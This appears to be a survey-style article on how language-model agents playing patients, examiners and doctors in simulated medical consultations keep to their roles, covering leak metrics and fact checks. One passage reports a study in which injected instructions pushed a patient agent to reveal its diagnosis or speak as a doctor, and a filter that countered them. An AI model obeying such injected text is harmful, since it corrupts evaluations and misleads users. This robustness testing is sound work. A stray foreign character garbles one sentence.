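# Role adherence of language-model agents in simulated medical consultations: patients, examiners and doctors

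## The roles in a simulated consultation and what each may know

In a simulated medical consultation, language models play the people who would take part in a real one. One model plays the patient and another the doctor, and often a third supplies test results or marks the doctor's work. Researchers use these simulations mainly to test medical AI, and the model they are testing plays the doctor.

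A language model continues the text it receives. It becomes an agent when researchers give it standing instructions (a prompt), a memory of the conversation and sometimes tools, such as a way to order a blood test, so that it acts as one participant. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of AI doctors under pressure from patients who want treatment they do not need, uses "agent" in this sense, for copies of a model that each have one role. Two agents in a consultation may run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and the facts they are given.

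Role adherence is how well an agent says and does what its role requires and avoids what it forbids. Most of the rules come from medical education, where people have played patients for more than half a century.

### Standardized patients and the OSCE

A standardized patient is a person who has learned to portray a particular patient in a realistic and repeatable way. *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1950s and the physicians Howard Barrows and Paula Stillman. National licensing examinations in Canada and the United States later adopted it. According to *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017), how closely the person must follow the script depends on the occasion. In a high-stakes examination, the portrayal should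 not vary, because every candidate must have the same chance. In teaching, the person may respond more freely to what a learner needs.

The examination is usually an OSCE, an objective structured clinical examination. Harden and colleagues introduced it in the 1970s because older examinations often judged a candidate on a single patient, and performance with one patient was a poor predictor of performance with the next (Rangiah, 2026, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*). In an OSCE, candidates pass through a circuit of timed stations, typically of 5 to 15 minutes. They may take a history from a standardized patient at one station and interpret an X-ray at another. Trained assessors score them on a checklist or a rating scale. A candidate scored on a checklist can miss something essential and still collect enough marks to pass the station, as *Development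 of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* points out, and this weakness also matters for AI testing.

A standardized patient's script separates what to say at the start from what to reveal only if the candidate asks, but people don't follow it perfectly. In *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014) filmed four stations of an examination for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta, and physicians compared the portrayals with the scripts. In a station about a father's failing memory, some standardized patients volunteered facts about his memory loss and confusion before the candidate asked. Baig and colleagues treat such variation as a source of error in the candidates' scores, and researchers now reason the same way about agents.

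Recruiting, training and retaining human players takes money and time, which *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) gives as the reason to look for a substitute. According to *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for patient simulation, simulators also give developers a repeatable test without the risks of trying a system on real users. Putting 500 cases to seven models once each takes 3,500 consultations, too many to run with people. Written examination questions would be cheaper still, but they give the model all the facts at once, so they cannot test whether it would have asked for them. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, a benchmark built from records of visits to general practitioners, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that diagnostic accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on average when models had to question the patient instead of receiving the same information at the outset.

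### One consultation in AI Hospital

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from 506 Chinese medical records, which many later simulations resemble. Each record is divided into three parts. The subjective part holds the symptoms, past illnesses and habits that a patient could report. The objective part holds test reports, and the last part holds the diagnosis, the reasons for it and the treatment. The patient agent receives the subjective part, an agent called the Examiner receives the objective part, an agent called the Chief Physician receives all three, and the doctor agent receives none.

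The patient agent speaks first, with a short complaint that GPT-4 had written from the record. The doctor agent then asks questions. Because three agents share the conversation, the patient agent must begin each message by stating whether it is for the doctor or the Examiner. When the doctor agent recommends a test, the patient agent requests it from the Examiner. The Examiner picks out the specific tests named in the request, rejecting a request that names none, and then looks up the results. If a test is missing from the record, the Examiner reports no abnormality, whereas the examiner in *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a recent design on the same pattern, replies that nobody carried out the test. The patient agent repeats the findings to the doctor agent, and the questioning continues.

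The consultation ends when the patient agent has heard a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a treatment plan, and adds an end marker to its message, or when the conversation reaches a fixed number of rounds. The doctor agent then writes a report on the symptoms, tests, diagnosis, rationale and treatment. The Chief Physician, who takes part only after the consultation has ended, compares each part of the report with the record and scores it from 1 to 4.

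The patient agent therefore answers questions, passes requests and results back and forth, and decides when the conversation ends. If it produced the end marker too early, the doctor agent might miss the chance to ask further questions.

Fan and colleagues checked whether the agents kept to these roles by having medical students read 50 consultations with each of four doctor models. The patient agent's answers were always relevant to the question and agreed with the record in 98.1% to 99.7% of cases. The Examiner handled at least 98.2% of test requests correctly. However, a patient agent that recited its whole history at the first question could score perfectly on both patient measures, because neither detects answers that are much too long.

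### Two jobs called "examiner"

The word "examiner" has two meanings in this literature. In AI Hospital, the Examiner supplies test results and the Chief Physician does the marking, whereas in an OSCE the examiner is the person who marks. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the OSCE to language models and keeps the OSCE meaning. One model acts as the student and a second, the "examiner", scores it. In human examinations the patient can also be the marker, as was the case in the United States licensing examination on which *MedQA-CS* was modelled and in two of the eight stations studied in *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006).

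The names "results examiner" and "marking examiner" distinguish two roles. A results examiner takes part during the consultation and can reveal too much to the doctor agent. A marking examiner that starts only after the consultation has ended cannot influence it, but can still grade it wrongly.

### The rules for each role

The table lists the usual rules when the doctor agent is being tested. An agent's knowledge here means the case facts in its instructions and what it has received during the conversation.

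| Role | What it knows of the case | What it must do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agent | Symptoms, history and circumstances; not the diagnosis, and in many designs not the test results | Answer truthfully from the case record, in everyday language, and keep to its persona (the personality, language level, memory and mood it has to show) | Volunteer facts reserved for a question; invent facts; offer a diagnosis; speak as the doctor or as an evaluator |
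| Doctor agent | The opening complaint at most; after that, only what it obtains | Ask questions, order tests, take the required steps of the case and reach a decision | Decide on too little information; invent findings; supply the patient's answers itself |
| Results examiner | Findings from physical examinations and tests | Return the result of the specific test requested, or the agreed reply if there is none | Add results that nobody requested; invent values; hint at the diagnosis |
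| Marking examiner | The reference answers or mark scheme, and the doctor agent's transcript or report | Score the doctor agent's work against the scheme | Help during the consultation; give credit for steps that did not happen |

Designs differ in detail, most of all in what the patient agent may know and report. *OpenHospital* (2026) hides examination reports from the patient agent, *CP-Env* (2025) gives it the physical findings but no laboratory results, and *Beyond the Individual* (2026) lets it report laboratory data when the doctor asks. Designs also differ in how the patient agent responds to questions that the case record does not answer. In *Beyond the Individual*, it must say that it cannot provide the detail. In *MedEasy* (2026), a system for training students, it may reply "No" or "It's normal", which gives the doctor a negative finding that is not in the case record.

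Whether volunteering information counts as a breach depends on the agent's instructions. MedEasy's patient may answer only what the doctor asks, but *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, gives some patients a "proactive" setting that lets them raise their own next point after answering. A count of breaches therefore means little without the instructions that the agent received.

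Researchers can keep a fact from the doctor agent in two ways. Leaving it out of the other agents' prompts is secure, because a patient agent cannot reveal a laboratory value it never received. Researchers can also include the fact and instruct the agent to hold it back, which is the only option for anything the doctor might legitimately ask about. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) labels each fact about its simulated psychiatric patients as one the agent should volunteer, bring up when the topic arises, give only in answer to a direct question, or withhold at first. Medical knowledge is harder to remove, since the patient agent's model was trained on the same textbooks as the doctor agent's and may recognise the显 disease from the symptoms it is given. Some prompts therefore include explicit prohibitions, such as TeleMedBench's "You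 are not a doctor" or the rule in *MentalHospital* (2026) that the patient agent must never switch to the role of doctor, evaluator, observer or record writer.

An invented case shows how an agent could breach each role. A 19-year-old woman has had stomach pain since yesterday. It began around the navel and has moved to the lower right. She is allergic to penicillin but should mention this only if asked. The record also contains a raised white blood cell count, an ultrasound scan showing a swollen appendix, and the diagnosis of appendicitis. The mark scheme gives a point for asking about allergies before prescribing.

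- **Patient agent:** the doctor agent asks when the pain began. The patient agent answers "yesterday" and goes on to describe how the pain moved, which nobody had asked.
- **Results examiner:** the doctor agent orders a blood count and receives the blood count and the ultrasound report.
- **Doctor agent:** it prescribes a penicillin without asking about allergies.
- **Marking examiner:** it finds the allergy in the case record and awards the point, although the transcript contains no question about allergies.

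The extra symptom and the unrequested scan are leaks, meaning information that the doctor agent should not have under the rules, or should not have yet. A leak is called oversharing when the patient agent volunteers the information.

### The system under test and the measuring instrument

Of these four breaches, only the missing allergy question is a finding about the doctor agent, which is the system under test. The patient agent, the results examiner and the marking examiner are the instrument that measures it, so their breaches are measurement errors. After the two leaks, a correct diagnosis of appendicitis no longer shows that the doctor agent can find out where the pain moved or would think to order a scan.

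SycoEval-EM follows this division. It evaluates the doctor agent and uses the same patient model with every doctor model, so that differences between patients do not affect the comparison. A shared patient model can still bias the results, because its errors may help some doctor agents more than others. If the patient volunteers too much, a doctor agent that asks poor questions benefits more than one that would have asked for the information anyway.

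Work on simulated customers gives an idea of the possible scale. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the term "illusory success" for a conversation in which the tested agent completes its task but the simulated user broke its own rules, for example by revealing key information too early. Illusory successes made up 48.1% to 60.6% of all successes with existing simulators and 33.6% with the paper's own simulator. Some of those agents might have succeeded anyway, so these successes are doubtful but not necessarily false. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), also on customer service, found critical simulator errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, but it counts an error as critical only if it could stop a competent agent from succeeding, which excludes errors that make the task too easy.

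The same concern applies to training a doctor agent on simulated consultations, because it can learn to rely on the patient agent's mistakes. *Doctor-R1* (2025) automatically discarded 13.82% of its simulated consultations because the patient agent had not followed its instructions.

Other uses test other participants. In teaching, a student plays the doctor and an agent plays the patient. The student can learn from forgetting to ask about allergies, but a patient agent that volunteers too much spoils the exercise, because the student gets the history without having to ask for it. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), raters judged that the patient agent disclosed information at an appropriate pace in almost all of its messages.

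Researchers can also test the patient agent itself. Mohammadi and colleagues had two psychology experts interview simulated patients in 30 cases, each in two versions, one played from the raw case and the other from a structured profile with the disclosure labels described above. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 raw-case interviews and 3 of the 30 structured-profile interviews. Their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 24 of the raw-case interviews and 29 of the structured-profile interviews. Because the interviewers are experts, a correct diagnosis here counts in favour of the patient agent. Yao and colleagues also test their marking examiner, by comparing its scores with those of human experts.

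### Role adherence, realism and medical competence

An agent can follow every instruction and still be unlike a real patient. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. This breaks no rule, because an agent told to play a moderately depressed patient has answered as one. Medical learners notice something similar in conversation. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) reviews evaluations that describe fluent dialogue with an "empathy gap". Realism can also conflict with adherence, since real patients ramble and volunteer information, and a patient agent that did so freely would ruin an examination. Rangiah describes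 the same tension between standardization and authenticity in the human OSCE.

Medical competence is also distinct from role adherence. A patient agent that correctly names its own appendicitis shows medical knowledge but breaks its role. Doctor agents commonly stay in role and still make bad decisions. Chen and colleagues' benchmark restricts models to the actions allowed at each stage, so none can treat a patient before making a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy in their test, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Role adherence and competence overlap for the doctor agent, because required steps such as asking about allergies are part of both the role and good medicine, but a wrong diagnosis after every required step is a failure of competence alone.

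## Measuring what the patient gives away

Patient agents tend to say too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems in simulating patients with language models. Measurements of what patient agents give away range from almost no leaks to a leak in more than half of consultations, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

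### Four kinds of leak

The 19-year-old with appendicitis from the earlier example could give away too much in four ways.

A simulated patient can give away the diagnosis by naming it. In an example from *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024), the doctor asks for the diagnosis, and the agent answers that it has a carcinoma of the nasopharynx (the upper part of the throat) and adds the stage code. Another version of the agent replies that it came for a diagnosis and that the doctor should supply one. The paper marks the first answer as a leak. But the agent also mentions that the hospital found the cancer in 2013 and that it has come back, and a real patient with that history would probably know the name of the disease. Measuring even this kind of leak therefore requires a rule about earlier diagnoses.

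She could overshare, as she did in that example by describing how the pain moved when the doctor had asked only when it began.

The patient could report something she could not know, such as her white blood cell count before anyone has taken blood. Whether this is a leak depends on the design. In *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, the doctor can ask the patient to have an MRI scan, and the patient agent should then report any result in its record. If an examiner agent supplies the results instead, it can leak information in different ways.

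Finally, the simulated patient could confirm the doctor's guess. If the doctor asks "Could this be appendicitis?" and she answers "Yes", the doctor becomes certain of the diagnosis even though she has added no symptom or medical term. A real patient could only answer that she doesn't know.

A scorer needs different information to detect each kind of disclosure. A list of names and synonyms is often enough to detect a named diagnosis. To detect oversharing, the scorer must compare the reply with the question. To detect impossible knowledge, it must know which tests the patient has had by that point. It cannot detect confirmation from the reply alone, which may be just "yes".

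### Ten types of doctor action

*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed attempt to measure leaks. Their patient agent, the State-Aware Patient Simulator, classifies each message from the doctor before it answers. Liao and colleagues define ten types of message, which they call actions, and set a required reply for each. The same rules therefore guide the agent and are used to score it.

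| Doctor's action | When it applies | Required reply |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | First message of the consultation | Give the main complaint |
| Effective inquiry | Specific question that the record answers | Give the corresponding information |
| Ineffective inquiry | Specific question that the record does not answer | Say no, or express uncertainty |
| Ambiguous inquiry | Question too vague or too broad | Ask for a more specific question |
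| Effective advice | Recommended test or treatment with a result in the record | Report that result |
| Ineffective advice | Recommended test or treatment with no result in the record | Follow the advice, or say no (the paper gives both) |
| Ambiguous advice | Recommendation too vague or too broad | Ask for a more specific recommendation |
| Demand | Request for a physical action, such as opening the mouth | Point out that the consultation is online |
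| Other topic | Message unrelated to medicine | Return to the consultation |
| Conclusion | Diagnosis, or the maximum length of the conversation | None |

The classification takes up to three steps. A language model first sorts the message into inquiry, advice, demand, other topic or conclusion. If the message is an inquiry or advice, the model then decides whether it is specific. "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" counts as vague, while a question about family history always counts as specific. For a specific message, the model searches the patient's record and either copies out the relevant passage or reports that there is none. The model that writes the reply receives this passage, the rule for that type of message and the conversation so far, but not the rest of the record.

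Nobody can carry out a scan in a text conversation, so when the doctor recommends a test, the patient behaves as if it had already taken place. Advice can therefore draw out information just as a question does. In the paper's sample consultation, a doctor model suggests seeing a specialist and having imaging such as a CT scan. The patient replies with the findings of an MRI scan, including which walls of the ear canal show thickened tissue. Few patients could give that much detail, but the answer is correct under these rules.

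Liao and colleagues noticed that doctor models could extract more information by repeatedly asking vague questions, which the rule on vague questions prevents. *Med-PMC* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes doctor models repeating questions like "Is there any other information?" It reduces the scheme to eight types of action and moves test results to a separate technician agent.

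A patient agent that answered vague questions in full would help some doctor models much more than others. In Liao and colleagues' hospital cases, 94% of QianWen's questions were specific, against 50% of InternLM's, so InternLM would have gained the most. However, doctors learn to begin a consultation with an open question, such as "Tell me what's been happening", and a patient agent that requires specific questions would treat that as a mistake.

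### The test questions and the scores

To test patient agents against these rules, Liao and colleagues took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient for ten rounds in each. GPT-4 then wrote questions of the preset types to fit the conversation, along with reference answers, and human reviewers corrected the answers and the question types. This produced 4,000 test questions, or eight for each of the 500 rounds, which fits one question for every type of action except initialization and conclusion. Because the questions come at different points in a conversation, researchers can also use them to check whether an agent gets worse as the conversation grows longer.

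Liao and colleagues score the replies in six ways. Two scores, guidance and focus, measure how the agent handles vague and off-topic messages. The other four concern the information it gives, and three of those use ROUGE-1, a standard measure of how many single words two texts share. Recall is the share of the reference text's words that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference text.

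- **Accuracy** = average recall of the relevant passage, over replies to effective inquiries and effective advice.
- **Honesty** = share of replies to ineffective inquiries and ineffective advice that contain at least one word from a list of negative words.
- **Passive** = average precision against the whole record, minus average precision against the relevant passage, over replies to effective inquiries and effective advice.
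- **Cautious** = average precision against the whole record. According to the paper's prose, this covers replies to ineffective actions, but the printed formula covers effective ones.

Suppose the appendicitis patient's record reads: "The pain began yesterday morning. It was first around the navel, then moved down and to the right. Allergic to penicillin." The doctor asks when the pain began, so the first sentence is the relevant passage. The patient agent replies: "The pain began yesterday near my navel, then moved down and right."

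The reply has 12 words. Ten of them (all but "near" and "my") appear somewhere in the record, which gives a precision of 10/12, or 0.83. Only four ("the", "pain", "began" and "yesterday") appear in the relevant passage, which gives 4/12, or 0.33. The passive score is therefore 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.50. If the agent had stopped after "yesterday", all four of its words would have appeared in both texts, and the score would have been 1 − 1 = 0. The passive score distinguishes the two replies, but accuracy is 0.80 for both because each contains four of the passage's five words.

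### Errors in the printed formulas

In this example, a higher passive score means more surplus information, but in the paper's text a lower score means the patient is giving more than the question asked for. The names "passive" and "cautious" describe good behaviour, so Liao and colleagues may have reversed the scale before plotting their results. A high score calculated from the printed formula indicates bad behaviour.

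The cautious score has a more serious problem. It is meant to catch a patient that leaks any information from the record when the doctor's question matches nothing in it. The printed formula instead averages over questions that the record does answer, where the patient is supposed to give information. In the example, the oversharing reply would score 0.83 and the restrained reply 1.00, so the restrained reply would look like the bigger leak. Liao and colleagues clearly intended the version they describe in prose, and the formula appears to contain the wrong action types.

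The rules for ineffective advice also conflict. If the doctor recommends a test that has no result in the record, the paper's table of actions requires the patient to follow the advice, while its text requires a negative answer. The honesty score follows the text, so a patient that replies "All right, I'll book that" obeys the table but gets no credit for honesty.

The scores also leave a gap for vague questions, where Liao and colleagues had found the loophole. The passive score covers effective actions and the cautious score is meant to cover ineffective ones, but vague questions get only the guidance score, which checks whether the reply contains a word from a list of suitable prompts. A reply such as "Could you be more specific? I'm allergic to penicillin and the pain has moved" could pass that check while giving away details the doctor hadn't specifically asked for.

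Liao and colleagues also gave the test to people playing the patient. Their simulator came closer to the human results than the other patient agents did, did better than plain GPT-4 on every measure, and varied less from round to round than the people did. The errors in the printed formulas do not necessarily affect these results, since the code may be correct.

### What word overlap misses

Even with the formulas corrected, counting shared words is a rough way to detect shared facts. Suppose the doctor asks the appendicitis patient whether her last period was late, which her record does not mention. "No, it was on time" reveals nothing from the record, but "it" and "was" both appear there, so the cautious score is 2/5, or 0.40. "No, but I'm allergic to penicillin" reveals the allergy she was supposed to withhold, and scores 3/6, or 0.50. Unless the scorer ignores common words, the two replies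 score almost the same. Both would also count as honest, because both contain "no".

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Asked when the pain began, the patient might answer, "Yesterday. Round my belly button at first, and now over by my hip." She has volunteered the same two facts as before, where the pain started and where it went. But only three of her 13 words appear in the record and one in the relevant passage, so the passive score drops from 0.50 to 0.15. Patient agents usually have instructions to use everyday language, and the better they follow them, the less oversharing the score detects.

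Wording may also affect comparisons between agents. The State-Aware Patient Simulator copies the relevant passage from the record before it writes a reply, so it is likely to reuse the record's words. This reuse could explain part of its lead over plain GPT-4 in accuracy.

Padding also lowers the score. Adding twelve words of small talk to the first reply would halve its passive score to 0.25, although the doctor would learn just as much.

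The count also doesn't reflect how much a word reveals about the diagnosis. "Then" and "navel" count equally, although pain that starts at the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis. If the patient says "I think it's appendicitis" and "appendicitis" is not in her record, the word adds nothing to the score.

The scheme has a different weakness when the record contains the diagnosis. Liao and colleagues report that it did in the 50 hospital cases on which they tested doctor models, a separate set from the 50 cases behind the 4,000 questions. Under their rules, the patient must confirm a correct guess such as "Is it appendicitis?", because the question is specific and the record answers it. GPT-4 chose the correct diagnosis in 64.0% of these cases and in 53.3% of a second set based on examination questions, where it had to work out the diagnosis from the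 facts. Liao and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the diagnosis being in the record, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

Counting facts avoids most of these problems. *DIPSY* (2026), which simulates psychiatric interviews, gives each patient a profile made up of separate items and produces each reply in two stages. If no item matches the question, the patient expresses uncertainty or reports that the symptom is absent. Mohta and colleagues' simulated psychiatric patients are meant to reveal each hidden fact only after the right situation arises and their trust in the clinician reaches a set level. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. A leak can then be defined exactly as a hidden fact that the patient states before its conditions are met.

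Each of the appendicitis patient's two replies about the onset contains one fact that the doctor asked for and two that the doctor did not, so counting facts gives the same result despite the different wording. Counting still requires identifying the facts in free text, and if another language model does this, its mistakes become part of the measurement.

### An audit for named diagnoses

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used human readers instead of word counts. The benchmark generates new cases from a medical encyclopedia and a database of diseases and symptoms. GPT-5 plays both the patient and the results examiner, and the doctor model has at most 15 turns. The patient agent's prompt describes the disease and instructs the agent to believe firmly that it has it. The agent must answer only the current question and add no extra information. The explicit ban on revealing the diagnosis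 appears only in a separate prompt for the opening complaint.

Five clinicians independently read the same 200 simulated cases. Three were practising doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and two were doctoral researchers with training in clinical diagnosis. For each case, they judged whether the patient or the results examiner had directly disclosed the confirmed diagnosis before the doctor agent made a diagnosis. By majority vote, they found no such disclosure in 99.0% of the cases. They also judged 93.5% of the cases realistic and medically consistent.

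That leaves two leaks in 200 cases. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, which is still low. This result is good evidence that a capable model playing a patient rarely names its disease, even when its prompt states it. The majority vote slightly understates the leak rate, because a leak that only two of the five clinicians noticed does not count.

However, the audit does not measure oversharing. As in AI Hospital, a patient agent could recite its whole history at the first question and still score perfectly, in this case by never naming the disease.

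Figures in ClinDEF suggest that the doctor models often received more than one fact per turn. The doctor's prompt allows one question or one test per turn, yet GPT-4.1-mini collected an average of 12.6 findings per case in 8.3 turns. The patient may have volunteered facts, or the doctor may have asked about two symptoms at once, which the patient's prompt allows for.

The audit's definition is also unclear about whether confirming a diagnosis counts as disclosure. A doctor agent in ClinDEF can ask about a diagnosis before committing to it, and the patient agent plays someone who firmly believes they have the disease. If the patient agent answers "yes", one clinician might count that as a direct disclosure, while another might not, because the doctor named the disease first.

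Models can avoid naming a disease more easily than they can avoid oversharing. The diagnosis is usually a word or short phrase, and it stays off limits for the whole conversation. To avoid oversharing, the agent must decide at every turn which of many true and relevant facts the question covers, and leave out the rest. The problem also occurs with a newer model. The simulated psychiatric patients in Mohammadi and colleagues' study ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and overshared in about a third of the raw-case interviews.

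### A wider list of forbidden facts

In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) counted a broader range of leaks in a simulator for Japanese students practising history-taking. Each of five invented cases, among them pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, had a list of four or five forbidden items, which could be the diagnosis, test results, facts meant only for the examiner, or conclusions about treatment. The patient agent, running on the small model gpt-4o-mini, had to withhold these items unless the student's questions properly led to them. A program asked the patient the same ten questions in every run of a case and checked the replies against fixed patterns. Harada ran each case 20 times under each set of conditions, for 100 consultations per set.

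With ordinary questions, the agent disclosed forbidden information 0.60 times per consultation. Its answers were otherwise very accurate, scoring 0.947 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the expected facts it gave with how many of its facts were correct. An agent can therefore report its case accurately and still disclose what it should withhold. It also never refused a question, which Harada suggests may partly reflect too much willingness to comply.

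Harada's 95% confidence interval for the average number of disclosures per consultation, 0.502 to 0.698, is as narrow as it can be for whole-number counts with this average. Exactly 60 consultations must therefore have contained one disclosure each, and the other 40 none. This would happen if three cases produced one disclosure in each of their 20 runs and the other two cases produced none. If so, the average describes a few specific questions in a few cases and may not hold for other cases.

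Harada mainly wanted to see what happens when someone inserts contaminated instructions into the conversation, for example to make the patient reveal the diagnosis or answer as a doctor. When these instructions were attached to the student's question, the agent stopped giving most of the correct history. Leaks also fell close to zero, because the agent was no longer talking about the case. A simple filter that removed the added instructions restored the accurate answers, and leaks returned to about their earlier level. A low leak count is therefore reassuring only if the patient is still answering questions correctly.

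Harada's automatic check found no departures from the patient role under any condition. But Harada describes the effect of the direct instructions as a collapse of that role, so the check probably missed some failures.

ClinDEF's 1% and Harada's 60% are compatible because the models differ in strength and Harada's list includes test results and other facts that the ClinDEF clinicians had no reason to mark. Neither study counts ordinary symptoms that the patient mentions too early.

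### Measuring and reducing oversharing

*Patients with personality* (Schlager and colleagues, 2026) addresses oversharing more directly. According to Mohta and colleagues, each simulated patient has a personality based on HEXACO, a psychological model whose six dimensions include honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A hidden state controls how the patient talks, how cooperative it is and what it discloses. The patient reveals more medical facts as the doctor asks repeated and targeted questions. A summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, *New AI framework simulates realistic patient personalities for LLM testing*, reports significantly less oversharing than with earlier methods and realism close to that of human actors. It gives no figures, so the improvement cannot be compared with the counts from ClinDEF or Harada.

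Under this design, a scorer can't tell from the transcript alone whether a disclosure is a leak. If a guarded patient should reveal its drinking only after several questions, the same sentence is a leak in reply to the first question but a correct answer to the third. The scorer also needs the patient's hidden state at that moment, or at least the rule that governs it. Mohta and colleagues object that the method ignores how the doctor's manner affects the patient's willingness to talk, so they give their own patients a level of trust.

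### Real patients volunteer information too

Real patients volunteer information, so a patient agent that never does makes the doctor agent's task harder than it would be in a clinic. For the same reason, scoring every volunteered fact as an error penalises normal behaviour.

*Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024) notes that standardized patients in an assessment typically do not volunteer information to the doctor. An agent that replaces them should not volunteer it either.

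Other simulations can allow for talkative patients if the researchers decide in advance who is talkative and about what. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain care to patients leaving hospital, defines five patient personalities. The neutral patient must answer "without volunteering extra information", so an unrequested detail breaches that role, though it may be in character for the anxious patient, who worries excessively about symptoms. A fair count of oversharing would also exclude the facts that Mohammadi and colleagues label for the patient to volunteer.

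Planning also keeps the test fair, because two doctor agents given the same case can then receive the same volunteered facts, however they phrase their questions.

The objection does hold when researchers want to predict how a doctor agent will perform with real patients. A simulated patient that volunteers nothing is then as unrealistic as one that volunteers everything, and researchers have to observe real patients to find the right amount. Liao and colleagues' comparison with people helps, but those people were playing patients under the same rules as the agents. Recordings of real consultations, scored fact by fact as the simulated ones are, would give a better target.

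## Checking the patient's facts and personality

A patient agent that withholds everything it should can still spoil a consultation by giving false answers or answering out of character. Suppose the doctor asks the appendicitis patient whether she has any allergies, and her record lists only penicillin. "No" contradicts the record, and "Penicillin and latex" adds an invented allergy. "Penicillin, it gives me a rash" adds a detail that the record neither supports nor rules out. If her persona is a woman who distrusts doctors, a prompt and friendly "Yes, penicillin" is accurate but out of character.

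Fact checks usually catch the contradiction and the invented allergy. They differ on how to treat the rash, and they miss the friendliness altogether.

### Checking facts sentence by sentence

In *PATIENTSIM*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built simulated emergency patients from real hospital records and checked their replies one sentence at a time. Each patient has a profile of 24 items, such as allergies, medication and present illness. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the patient's sentences by type. Greetings, expressions of emotion, questions and remarks about the conversation itself need no fact check. If a sentence gives information, the model finds the related profile items and decides whether each one supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

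Kyung and colleagues tested eight models as the patient on 52 profiles, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. Of the sentences that could be compared with the profile, between 93.9% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 98.1% (Llama 3.3 70B) agreed with it, and the rest contradicted it. The two smallest models made the most errors, and Kyung and colleagues attribute this to their difficulty with long texts.

These figures may be slightly too high because, under the printed formula, a sentence passes if any one profile item supports it. If a patient with a penicillin allergy said "It started yesterday and I'm not allergic to anything", the sentence would pass because the first half is true, even though the second half is false and could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin.

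### Details missing from the record

No record covers every question a doctor might ask. In Kyung and colleagues' test, between 31.6% and 48.8% of the sentences that gave information contained something that wasn't in the profile, depending on the model. Such additions are common even allowing for the test's strict rule, which counts "sharp pain" as new information if the profile mentions only pain.

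The patient agent could reply "I don't know", which invents nothing but sounds odd when the doctor has asked what the pain feels like. It could also make up a plausible answer. Kyung and colleagues allow this and rate the plausibility of each addition from 1 to 4. Four general practitioners rated the additions made by Llama 3.3 70B, and the average rating was 3.91. Each practitioner read 39 conversations containing about 616 such sentences, and each sentence was assigned to three of them.

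The ratings show that the additions fit the patients, but not that they are harmless in a test. For example, the appendicitis patient's record does not mention whether she has vomited, so she could plausibly answer "yes" or "no" if the doctor asks. But vomiting is common in appendicitis, so "yes" makes the diagnosis easier. Two doctor agents could ask the same question, receive opposite answers and have different chances of success, even though both answers would get full marks for plausibility.

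Some gaps in the patient's record are easier to interpret. Kyung and colleagues treat the lists of allergies, medication, medical devices and family illnesses as complete, so the patient may deny an unlisted latex allergy without inventing anything. The prompts in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* distinguish between facts the patient does not know, facts the patient is unsure of, absent symptoms, and matters the source transcript does not cover. The agent may make up an answer only in the last case. *TeleMedBench* normally leaves missing facts unknown. Its patient may add a minimal detail if "I don't know" would be clearly implausible, but may never invent test results, image findings or past care.

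The scoring rules differ too. The table shows what happens if the patient describes "a stabbing pain" and the record mentions only pain.

| Check | How it treats "stabbing" | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalHospital* | A fact without support in the record | Lowers precision |
| Kyung and colleagues | New information | Receives a plausibility rating |
| Chen and colleagues | Unsupported content | The reply fails on factual consistency |
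| *TeleMedBench* | Nothing in the record to compare it with | Does not affect factual accuracy |

A patient agent that embroidered every answer could therefore score close to 100% on TeleMedBench's measure and badly on MentalHospital's.

### Probes for recall and invention

In an ordinary consultation, the doctor may never ask a question that would lead the patient agent to invent something. *MentalHospital* therefore tests the patient agent with prepared questions, called probes. It uses 12 probes for each of 20 psychiatric cases, which gives 240 replies for each version of the patient agent tested.

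An open-recall probe, such as "Tell me about the pain," has the patient describe an experience with little guidance. It tests whether the agent can produce the facts in its record without a list of prompts.

A targeted-fact probe is a question about one attribute of a symptom, such as when it began, how often it occurs, how severe it is or what sets it off. The agent has to find the right detail and not substitute a typical one.

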